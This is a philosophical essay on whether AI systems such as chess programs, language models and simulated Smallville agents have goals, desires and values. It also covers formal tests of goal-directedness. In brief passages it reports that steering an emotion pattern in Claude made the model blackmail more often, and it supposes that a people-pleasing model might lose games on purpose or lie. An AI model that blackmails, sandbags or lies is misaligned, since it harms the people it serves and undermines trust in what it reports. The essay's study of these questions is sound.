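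Now suppose the rook is bait, and taking it lets White force checkmate six moves later. Someone who treats the computer as an ideal player will predict that it leaves the rook alone. Someone who has read the program knows that it doesn't search six moves ahead, and correctly predicts that it will take the rook. The first person can still say that the computer wants to win but hasn't noticed the checkmate, which is what we would say about a human player.

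In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) ranks the physical stance as the most reliable for prediction, followed by the design stance and then the intentional stance, but the more reliable stances usually require far more calculation. He also admits that in chess the intentional stance typically rules out only about ninety percent of the legal moves.

### Is the goal a useful fiction?

*Real Patterns* is largely an argument against reading Dennett as saying that the computer doesn't really want to win and that we only find it convenient to pretend it does. He is easy to read that way because a stance is something people adopt.

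Dennett starts with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting and ending with black, so the picture shows five black bars, with a few dots in the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars plus a list of the wrong dots takes fewer. Naming one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits, so nine wrong dots add only about 90 bits to a short rule. With more noise the list gets longer, until the rule saves nothing and there is no pattern left. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern in the data is real if some description of the data takes fewer bits than sending them dot by dot, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

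His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off or stays off. The grid has no other rules, yet a certain group of five cells, called a glider, moves diagonally across it, and mathematicians have proved that gliders and similar shapes can make up a general-purpose computer. One estimate is that a self-reproducing version would need about 10^13 cells, which would fill a screen some three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

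That computer could play chess. To predict its next move from the grid's rules, you would have to follow trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. But if you know which streams of gliders stand for which moves, you can predict the move in your head by asking what a good player would do, though you might be wrong. Somebody who knew the grid's rules perfectly but never thought of chess would miss this regularity, even if they could see every cell.

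Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are about as real as centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but it is useful in physics because it helps represent real forces. His "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. Astrology is a better example of a fiction, because its followers see detailed patterns everywhere but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

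He also insists that these patterns affect what happens. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the best explanation is what the sign leads people to believe, not its typeface.

Jerry Fodor held that a belief is real only if the pattern in behavior also shows up in the brain, as a structure with the right form. Dennett replies that many small processes can add up to an orderly result even if none of them is orderly in that way. In *True Believers*, he had described two extremes. Having a belief might be like having a virus, an objective fact about your insides, or like having style or talent, where the answer depends on what the questioner is interested in. His own view takes something from each, because the pattern is objectively there but only someone who looks for reasons will see it.

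### What drops out

If goals are patterns of this kind, it doesn't matter whether the chess player is made of silicon, neurons or squares on a grid. A system with the same organization as the novelist, in the same surroundings, would behave as she does, so it would also want to finish the book. Dennett therefore reaches Chalmers's conclusion about copies without a theory of what goes on inside them.

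But Dennett also attributes goals to systems that are organized quite differently. One chess program might search through thousands of positions, while another, a neural network, picks a move after processing the board once. If both reliably take free rooks and avoid traps, then on his view both want to win. Unlike Lewis, Dennett doesn't require a separate inner state for the desire, so two machines that carry out different computations could share a goal, which makes a goal even less tied to its material than a computation is.

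### Thermostats

Dennett accepts that we can take the intentional stance even toward a thermostat, so his theory seems to imply that very simple systems have goals. Many people regard this as a good reason to reject it.

The usual reply is that predicting well must mean predicting better than the alternatives. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, power (how many independently specifiable situations it covers) and tractability (how easily it yields predictions). "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is tractable but has no power, because we can only tell that an apple wants to fall by seeing it fall. "She bought coffee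 because she wanted some" has more power, because it also suggests that she won't want a fourth cup and may be back tomorrow.

Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds what he calls a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and it isn't credible that one chemical explanation covers all of these cases and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food gives them a single explanation that the chemistry doesn't provide. A thermostat's strip bends and closes the same contact every time, so one mechanism already covers everything that the supposed desire explains.

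I think this works, though it has the odd consequence that whether a thing has desires depends on how simply its behavior can be explained without them. If a biologist discovered that a single reflex produced everything a certain worm did, we would have to conclude that the worm had never wanted anything. A defender can accept that, since we do change our minds about worms in roughly this way. A thermostat might also still have a goal in the broadest sense.

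Other interpretationists add a different kind of condition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls a theory "pure" if being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, and "supplemented" if the system must also meet some background condition. The paper concludes that language agents, which are programs built around a language model, have beliefs and desires under every viable theory of either kind and under the dispositional theories closest to them.

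### Do language models intend anything?

Lederman and Mahowald test the idea on language models. They first defend its rival, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a technology for passing on human writing, like a library or a photocopier, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Its sentences mean something only because the human sentences in its training data did. The view also covers new sentences. If a crude program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data, the result, "Plato was born in 1564", is false but still gets its meaning from human writers.

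It is harder to explain how new names refer. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody in its training data had used the name for him, so the name can't get its reference from that data.

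Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the name's reference comes from the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers in training, its developers, the user or the reader, and they find a counterexample to each proposal. For instance, if a machine that generated random prompts happened to produce the prompt they used, no user would have intended anything, but "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. If the model itself can intend this, its intention would explain the reference.

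Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that language models have intentions, of the undemanding sort that interpretationists believe in. The evidence is only as strong as the intuition that the name refers, and they have some sympathy for bibliotechnists who deny that it does. Their more general argument doesn't depend on names. If you tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will output that Lu reads French and holds office hours. An explanation in terms of the model's billions of weights would be accurate, but nobody could use it to predict the next answer. The explanation that the model believes Lu is a professor is easy to use and mostly right. Lederman and Mahowald expect such explanations to remain useful as researchers learn more about the insides of models, just as people still explain a friend's behaviour by what the friend wants, despite advances in neuroscience.

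*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches a similar position. It argues that people's habit of ascribing beliefs and desires to language models gives us a reason to do the same, though further evidence could defeat that reason. It also argues that we should be more careful about ascribing consciousness to them.

### Does the same goal turn up tomorrow?

A desire should also lead to action, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for this inconclusive. They don't think it matters that a language model can only produce text, since we could imagine a person who could act only through text and still wanted things. They also mention experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents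 are stronger evidence, because they break a large task into parts, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about these agents: users set the goals, each session starts from nothing, and training may produce a patchwork of dispositions that shifts with the prompt.

If interpretationism is true, it doesn't seem to matter much that a model's goal comes from someone else or doesn't last long. A builder who puts up a wall because the client asked for one still wants to put up the wall, and a desire can last for only an afternoon. Inconsistency is a real problem, because a small change in wording can lead a model to behave quite differently, which makes it hard to say what all the behaviour is for. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one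 wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write you a poem. They also suggest that the model might have one stable goal behind all the variety, such as pleasing the user, in which case some of the inconsistency would be lying.

These replies lead to different predictions. If the stable goal is to please, a chess-playing model should start losing on purpose once it is clear the user would enjoy winning. Goldstein and Levinstein call for roughly this kind of experiment, in which researchers vary the prompt and check whether a model's strategy in a game stays the same.

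The first reply also raises the question of what has the goal. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that it could be the character a model plays, and compares a conversation to a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The character's mental states would be patterns in the exchange between user and model, recorded in the text so far. They could then continue even if the company switched the conversation to another model halfway through, which illustrates how little internal organization matters on an interpretationist view.

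### Quasi-desires

Chalmers has proposed a way to use this approach without accepting interpretationism, which he says most philosophers reject. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-desires something if an appropriate scheme for interpreting behaviour would interpret the system as desiring it. An interpretationist would define desire itself this way, but Chalmers defines only quasi-desire this way and leaves open whether a quasi-desire is ever a real desire.

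Attributing quasi-desires to a system is useful when two people agree about what a coding agent will do next but not about whether it has a mind. As Chalmers says himself, it doesn't establish much, because quasi-desires are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has a quasi-desire to cover the floor.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that systems qualify for quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires too easily for these states to be of interest. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned the user's statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon also points out that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like context-dependent predictions than psychological states.

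An appropriate scheme can answer the complaint about ELIZA by including Lederman and Mahowald's tests. They argue that treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than treating it as curious does. The model playing a villain is a harder case. One could say that it has a lasting quasi-desire to play whatever part the user requests, but that would explain almost any behaviour, so it would predict very little until we knew the part.

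### A table of answers

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that can respond sensibly in any conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length in advance. The machine finds one that begins like the conversation so far and types out the next line. Block thought that all the intelligence the machine showed belonged to its programmers.

A lookup table could play chess exactly as the program that took the rook does, if it listed the program's reply to every sequence of moves an opponent could make. If the opponent has about 30 options each turn, a 40-turn game needs around 30^40, or 10^59, entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. The table wouldn't compare moves or look ahead, and nothing in it would function as a desire to win. But it still seems to want to win by Dennett's criterion, because "it is trying to win"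 compresses the table's entries as well as it compresses the program's moves.

An interpretationist could correctly reply that nobody could build such a table, so anything we actually meet that plays this well must be working out its moves. That explains why behaviour is such good evidence, but it treats behaviour as a sign of the right organization, which interpretationism was supposed to make unnecessary. The theory could also require that the system not be a lookup table, but then organization would matter again.

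The remaining option is to accept that the table has the goal. This is more plausible for goals in the broadest sense than for desires. For each defence, the table lists a move that tends to defeat it, and those moves would beat an opponent whether or not the table is really trying to win.

Some sceptics suspect that language models are tables of this sort, which store answers and adapt them with shallow tricks. Goldstein and Levinstein cite two experiments against this. In one, a small network learning clock arithmetic first memorized its examples, scoring 100 percent on those and poorly on new ones. With more training it learned a general method, did well on the new sums and lost the parts that had stored the answers. In the other, researchers trained a model on Othello games but left out all those that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The model played just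 as well after the missing opening. These results suggest that memorization doesn't explain everything such networks do, though they don't show that either network wanted anything.

### A man who drinks coffee in the morning

Even if behaviour is enough for having a goal, it might not settle which goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a strong version of this. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

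Suppose a man always orders coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. Here are three explanations:

| Planner | Reward for coffee in the morning or tea in the evening | Reward for the other choices | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, whatever the rewards |

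In the first row he likes what he orders. In the second he dislikes it and is perfectly bad at getting what he likes. In the third he has no preferences, only a habit. All three produce the same orders on every day of his life. The second row works for any agent, because reversing both the planner and the reward cancels out. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

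Watching him for longer won't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows his whole policy. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that turns it into his behaviour.

A natural thought is that the first explanation is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they show that it doesn't help. Take the simplest explanation there is. Running it gives you the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into the indifferent explanation, which is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest. The anti-rational explanation needs only a couple of minus signs more than the rational one. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that made any chosen explanation short.)

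They also argue, less formally, that the explanation we would believe about a person is longer than the indifferent one. It has to include all their biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. So a preference for simplicity may even favour the wrong explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. An interpretationist can say that the assumptions are part of what "desire" means. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which desiring something is being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By that definition, a man who knowingly gets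 himself coffee every morning can't count as wanting to avoid it. Sometimes the minus signs reflect only a choice of notation, as when one engineer writes a program to maximize a score and another writes the same program to minimize the negative of that score.

The explanation that the man is indifferent is a bigger threat, because it treats him as one of Block's tables. But a list of habits works for him only because his habit covers just two situations. For someone who gets coffee in strange cities, during strikes and with a broken kettle, such a list would be useless for prediction, so a test that includes tractability would favour attributing a desire. Armstrong and Mindermann's measure counts only the length of the program, not how easy it is to use.

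Ordinary irrationality is harder to deal with. A smoker might want to quit but have little willpower, or he might want to smoke and be good at getting what he wants. Both descriptions are reasonable and could fit all his smoking, but a friend deciding whether to hide his cigarettes would want to know which is true.

Dennett thinks the question of what someone really wants may have no answer. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently and bet on what she will do. Each makes some mistakes that the other avoids, and each treats his own mistakes as noise. Both could bet successfully over a lifetime while disagreeing about crucial cases, and Dennett holds that no deeper fact would make one of them right about what Ella really wants.

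A smoker's behavior doesn't seem enough to settle whether he wants to quit but lacks the willpower, or wants to keep smoking. If someone gave him a drug that only strengthened his willpower, he would stop if the first description is right and carry on if the second is. Even if nobody ever gives him the drug, how he would respond to it depends on what is already going on in his head.

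## Do wanting and valuing take more than a tendency to act?

A drug that strengthened the smoker's willpower would help him act on a disposition he already had. Dispositionalists think wanting consists of dispositions like this. A person can want to quit without ever trying to, just as sugar can be soluble without ever dissolving.

Robert Stalnaker defines desire and belief in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true, along with everything else one believes. Because these definitions depend on each other, as Lewis's do, nobody can identify a desire from a single action.

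In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini call theories like this narrow, because they include only what people are disposed to do and think. Wide dispositionalism adds what people are disposed to feel. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, and her thoughts keep turning to it. She also finds the idea of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant. Those feelings are part of the wanting on a wide theory but side effects on a narrow one.

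The difference between narrow and wide theories matters for Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues (2023) populated with language agents. Each agent is a language model with a file of sentences about what it has observed, what it wants and what it plans. One agent, whose description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into the plan. On a narrow theory the agent wanted the party, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentence stating its goal is the best candidate for being that desire. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a wide theory of belief, on which something with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline case of believing. If the same goes for desire, an agent that plans parties but feels nothing is a borderline case of wanting them.

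### The Weather Watchers

Narrow theories have trouble explaining desires that nobody can act on. Someone might want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour regardless of anything they do. A defender can call these wishes rather than desires, but that is harder to say about Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers (1994). These intelligent creatures are rooted to the ground, deeply interested in the local weather, and by nature incapable of any behaviour. If they want sunshine, wanting can't be a disposition to act.

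Strawson linked desire to pleasure instead. On his view, wanting sunshine is, roughly, being disposed to feel pleased when you think the sun has come out. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, revises this to cover people like Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport again, but only while she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. Once she believes she will, she loses interest, so she never feels the pleasure described in Strawson's definition. Smithies therefore defines desire as a disposition to feel pleasure in what you imagine, when you imagine it. Charlotte fits this definition because she enjoys the thought of watching the sport.

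Smithies also uses a case from David Lewis of a man whose pain feels just like ours but has very different causes and effects. Suppose the pain moves him to keep his hand over a flame. A theory based on action implies that he wants the pain to continue. Smithies thinks the man wants it to stop, and that his wiring prevents him from acting on that desire.

The theory also implies that desire is missing in some cases where it seems obvious. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that rats with raised dopamine run faster towards sugary food but lick their lips no more often when they eat it, and will even work for food that seems to disgust them. On Smithies's view these rats probably don't want the food, because motivation isn't enough for desire. He thinks the same of someone who takes no pleasure in the thought of doing their duty and does it only because they believe it is right. We could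 use the word "desire" this way, but we would then need another word for whatever makes the rats run towards the food.

If Smithies is right, the party planner in Smallville wanted a party only if it could enjoy the thought of one. He also points out that desire could then be defined by its causal role only if pleasure could be too, and many philosophers think pleasure can't be. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if aliens landed, we could plausibly find out what they wanted while still unsure whether they were conscious.

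Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give three replies to the claim that language models can't want anything because they feel no pleasure:

- Pleasure isn't needed. Josh wants to run yet another 50-kilometre race, though he takes no pleasure in its seeming that he has done so.
- If desire does need pleasure, what matters is that pleasure links desire to action. Any state that makes that link will do, even if it works differently from ours.
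- If desire needs pleasure of a more experiential kind, the evidence that language models have desires is also evidence that they feel it.

Smithies could say that Josh enjoys the thought of the race beforehand, or that he runs only because he thinks he should. In the last reply, Cappelen and Dever accept the sceptic's premise that desire requires pleasure, but they infer that models have pleasures, whereas the sceptic infers that models have no desires. Which inference is better depends on how good the evidence is that models have desires. That evidence consists of what models say and do, and it won't persuade someone who doubts that a sprinting rat wants its food.

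Researchers can look for states that function like pleasure without knowing whether anyone feels them, and the middle reply requires only such states. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews three studies that claim to have found them. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read short stories about 171 emotions. The main dimension along which the resulting patterns differed correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made the model blackmail more often. But the model used the same patterns to represent the emotions of its users, of fictional characters and of the assistant it plays. The patterns could therefore affect its behavior without the model being in those states, just as a novelist can use her understanding of a heroine's despair to decide what the heroine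 does next without being in despair herself.

Ren and colleagues showed each model transcripts of two conversations, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. Williams argues that experiments of this kind don't adequately separate pleasure from a preference, a value judgement or role-play. A pleasure theorist needs that separation, because if "pleasure" just means that the model picks one conversation over another, the theory is no longer an alternative to Stalnaker's.

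### Radio Man

Warren Quinn (1993) imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear anything, whether music or the news. Quinn couldn't see how this state gave him even a slight reason to turn on a radio.

A woman who tends to stutter doesn't want to stutter, and a definition of wanting that mentions beliefs about means can exclude her. Radio Man's tendency to turn on radios is more than a tic. He would presumably look for another socket if he found a radio unplugged, so he satisfies Stalnaker's definition. A language model that ends every reply with an offer of more help, even after the user has said goodbye, is like the woman who stutters. It would be more like Radio Man if it shortened its answers to make room for the offer under a word limit.

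Quinn thought that what Radio Man lacks is the thought that turning on radios leads to something good. The simplest theory along these lines is that to want something is to believe that it is good. Lewis found a problem with the version on which a rational person wants a thing exactly as strongly as they believe it to be good. Suppose a mother thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she will go to a school meeting (A) and, independently, a 1/2 chance that going would be good (G). Her desire to go should then have a strength of 1/2. Now she learns only that at least one of A and G is true. Her confidence in G rises:

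P(G | A or G) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3

But in the decision theory Lewis used, the strength of her desire depends on what she expects if she goes, and if she goes, "A or G" is true anyway. So her desire stays at 1/2 while her belief rises to 2/3. Defenders of the theory have responded by reformulating it in different ways.

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid the problem by saying that what we want *appears* good to us, whatever we believe. Another drink can look good to someone who is sure it isn't, just as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rats are hard for both versions to explain, since they seem to want to get away from cats without representing anything as good.

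The Smallville agent's file could easily include a sentence like "The party would be good for the town," and the agent could plan accordingly. If the agent has beliefs at all, that might satisfy the belief version. It is much less clear what it would take for the party to appear good to the agent, especially if an appearance has to be an experience.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a way to exclude compulsions without mentioning goodness or feeling. They use Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to do something and being genuinely attracted to it, and propose that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at that action by reasoning towards its basic goals. Some simpler systems might also meet this condition. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems which search ahead through a model of their environment can reasonably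 be said to act for reasons. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal explains only why the agent is attracted to sending invitations. Its basic goal of having a party is a line of text that somebody typed, and the agent might be merely disposed to pursue that goal, as Radio Man is merely disposed to turn on radios.

### What teaches a system

Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Dretske's, holds that to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. When a child who wants praise hears some, the praise strengthens whatever she did to get it. Schroeder uses neuroscience to argue that a single structure, the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system, causes the actions, the pleasures and some of the shifts of attention that we associate with desire. Since this system's output is a learning signal, he takes desire to be the mechanism that produces the learning.

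Carolyn Morillo thought that the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system simply is pleasure, and that desires are episodes of pleasure. If that were true of every possible creature, nothing without dopamine could want anything, and wanting would depend on material almost as literally as wetness does. But rats deprived of their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, which suggests that dopamine is at most one cause of pleasure.

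Schroeder's theory doesn't require dopamine, but it implies that a creature could want sunny days without feeling good about them or ever being moved to act. The Weather Watchers, by contrast, could at least look forward to the sun. Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, so he can reply that a desire might lack the features by which we usually recognize one.

Butlin describes DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, with changes in the score as its reward. It isn't obvious that DQN represents this reward in the way Schroeder's theory requires. A child learns from praise only if she recognizes it, but DQN receives its reward as a number from outside. Perhaps the scoring program should count as part of the system, in which case the reward would come from within it.

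Once engineers have trained and released a language model, nothing it represents changes its weights. On Schroeder's theory, the model then seems to have no desires, however persistently it works on a task, unless its adjustments within a conversation count as reward-based learning. Butlin would still say it has goals if the right kind of past learning explains what it does.

*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) redefines wanting so that an organism wants something if its reward system predicts that the thing will be rewarding. This definition could cover systems that have stopped learning, because their predictions can remain. The system that learned the route along the corridor to the exit would still predict a value of 0.81 for the step out of A after its engineers stopped training it. A released language model might contain predictions like this, or it might only have habits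 left by training.

### Wanting to want

A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that he didn't. Lewis identifies valuing with this second kind of attitude, which he calls "just desiring to desire", as quoted by Tenen (2022) in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*. So the smoker values giving up if he wants to want to give up, even as he lights another cigarette. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, holds roughly that something is a value if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it.

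Lewis counts a desire about one's own desires as valuing only if the person has it for its own sake. If someone wants not to act on an urge to yell at a drunk in the street, but only because the drunk might throw rocks at the window, he doesn't yet value tolerance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how often people's desires about their own desires meet this requirement.

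Suppose somebody adds a line to the Smallville agent's file: "You want to care more about your guests than about the size of the party". For Lewis, the line would have to work as a desire, which on a narrow theory means it would have to dispose the agent to change what it wants. The agent might rewrite the goal in its file, or reject a plan that would make it care more about the party's size. It would also have to do this when nothing else depended on it. If it stopped as soon as users no longer rewarded it for sounding considerate, it would be like the man worried about his window.

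Other philosophers think valuing is closer to caring. Agnieszka Jaworska thinks caring about someone includes acting for their welfare for its own sake, paying attention to how they are doing, and responding with fear when they are in danger and relief when things turn out well. An agent could act and pay attention in these ways, but if the fear has to be felt, the agent would also have to be conscious to care.

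T. M. Scanlon defines valuing without the fear. In his definition, which Tenen quotes, to value something is to take oneself to have reasons to act in certain ways and hold certain positive attitudes towards it. A coding agent that valued its users' privacy in this sense would, among other things, treat a data leak as a reason to act, even if nobody had asked about the leak and fixing it would delay the agent's task.

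These accounts can differ on whether a person values something. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) describes Barak, who becomes so depressed that he no longer makes an effort for his partner Abby, responds to her ups and downs, or takes her needs into account. He still sincerely says that he values their partnership. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface account, valuing something means having enough of the characteristic dispositions in behaviour, emotion and deliberation, so Barak no longer values the partnership. On the layer account, valuing the partnership means being in an underlying mental state that represents it as valuable, so Barak may still value it.

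An AI companion could be Barak's opposite. It might remember all of Abby's appointments and put her needs first in every plan, although nothing inside it represented her as valuable. On the layer account, it would not value her. It might not value her on the surface account either, because Jahn and Beck allow that lacking a whole class of dispositions, such as emotional dispositions, could rule out valuing.

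### What would a copy keep?

Preference requires only a ranking, which is less than any of this. We can infer the size of the gaps in the ranking from a system's choices. If someone ranks tea above water and water above milk, and is indifferent between water for certain and a 70 percent chance of tea with a 30 percent chance of milk, then water is seven tenths of the way from milk to tea on their scale. Ren and colleagues fitted scales of a related kind to language models' answers. The answers were reasonably coherent, and more so in larger models, but a system can rank things coherently without feeling pleasure.

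The table takes each theory on its own terms. It sets aside Searle's view that a program can't give a state any content, as well as views that tie goals to self-production or history. "Preserved by organization" means that an exact functional copy in the same surroundings would have the same state.

| Notion | Preserved by organization? | Dependent on material? | Dependent on feeling? |
|---|---|---|---|
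| Goal-directed behaviour | yes | no, though reaching the goal may be | no |
| Desire as a disposition to act and think | yes | no | no |
| Desire as pleasure in prospect | only if feeling is | only if feeling is | yes |
| Desire as believing something good | yes | no | no |
| Desire as something's appearing good | yes, unless appearing is felt and feeling isn't preserved | only if appearing is felt and feeling is | perhaps |
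| Desire as what drives reward-based learning | yes, if the copy can still learn | no, unless reward means dopamine | no |
| Preference | yes | no | no |
| Valuing as desiring to desire | same as desire | same as desire | same as desire |
| Valuing as caring | only if feeling is | only if feeling is | yes, if its emotions must be felt |
| Valuing as treating something as a reason | yes | no | no |

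Where the table lists feeling in its last column, the other two columns depend on the dispute about consciousness. Chalmers thinks that systems with the same organization have the same feelings, so on his view a silicon copy of the novelist would keep every state in the table. Seth suspects that feeling requires life. Someone who accepts both his view and Smithies's should say that the copy wants nothing, while a follower of Stalnaker who also accepts Seth's view should say that it feels nothing but still wants to finish the book. All of them would expect the copy to keep working on the book.

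Even if Chalmers is right, we still wouldn't know whether the Smallville agent wanted its party in Smithies's sense, because the agent isn't a copy of anyone who enjoys parties. Someone would have to show that the agent's own organization produces pleasure. On Stalnaker's definition, the agent wanted the party because it kept going round the town with invitations and would have tried something else if nobody had accepted.

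## Can goal-directedness be measured?

Several research groups have tried to develop formal tests or scores for goal-directedness, based on what a system does or would do. Most started from Dennett's intentional stance, but their measures use different evidence, so two measures can give different results for the same system.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a record of behaviour. A device explanation gives a rule for reacting to inputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent explanation names a goal and says that the system mostly does whatever is best for reaching it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal odds, works out how probable the recorded behaviour is on each, and applies Bayes' rule:

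P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

One test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The test modelled the triangle either as an agent whose goal could be any of the balloons, or as a device that could react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. The device description still allows about 10^14 different rules. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

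| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, with probability 0.92 |

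The gap of about 6.9 for the magenta balloon means odds of roughly 900 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The method can also handle a change of goal. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. That path scored 92.1 for an agent with a single goal, 64.5 for a device and 30.3 for an agent that can switch goals.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating below the set temperature" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". Like a thermostat, AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the game of Go without searching ahead, only reacts to its input. But describing its rule takes a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short, so Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the network.

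The paper calls the resulting probability subjective, since it depends on which goals and rules the observer considers and how likely each seems beforehand. A triangle that made straight for an empty corner would fit none of the four goals, so it might well be classified as a device. Letting the observer consider every possible computer program doesn't solve this. A program can contain a planner, so the shortest device explanation is at most a fixed amount longer than the agent explanation, which limits how much more probable the agent explanation can be. If the observer also penalizes slow programs, the bias can reverse so that everything looks like an agent, and the paper suggests giving agents a handicap to compensate.

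### Would it act differently if the world did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. It argues that a system's actual behaviour isn't enough to identify it as an agent, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. "It wants to stop the water" fits everything the rock does, but the rock isn't an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

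Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Because of some ice, the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose someone starts putting the cheese on the right only one time in ten. A mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left. It will also choose left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way.

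The same kind of experiment can show what the mouse wants. If where it ends up no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to label each variable in a causal model as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and find out about every change.

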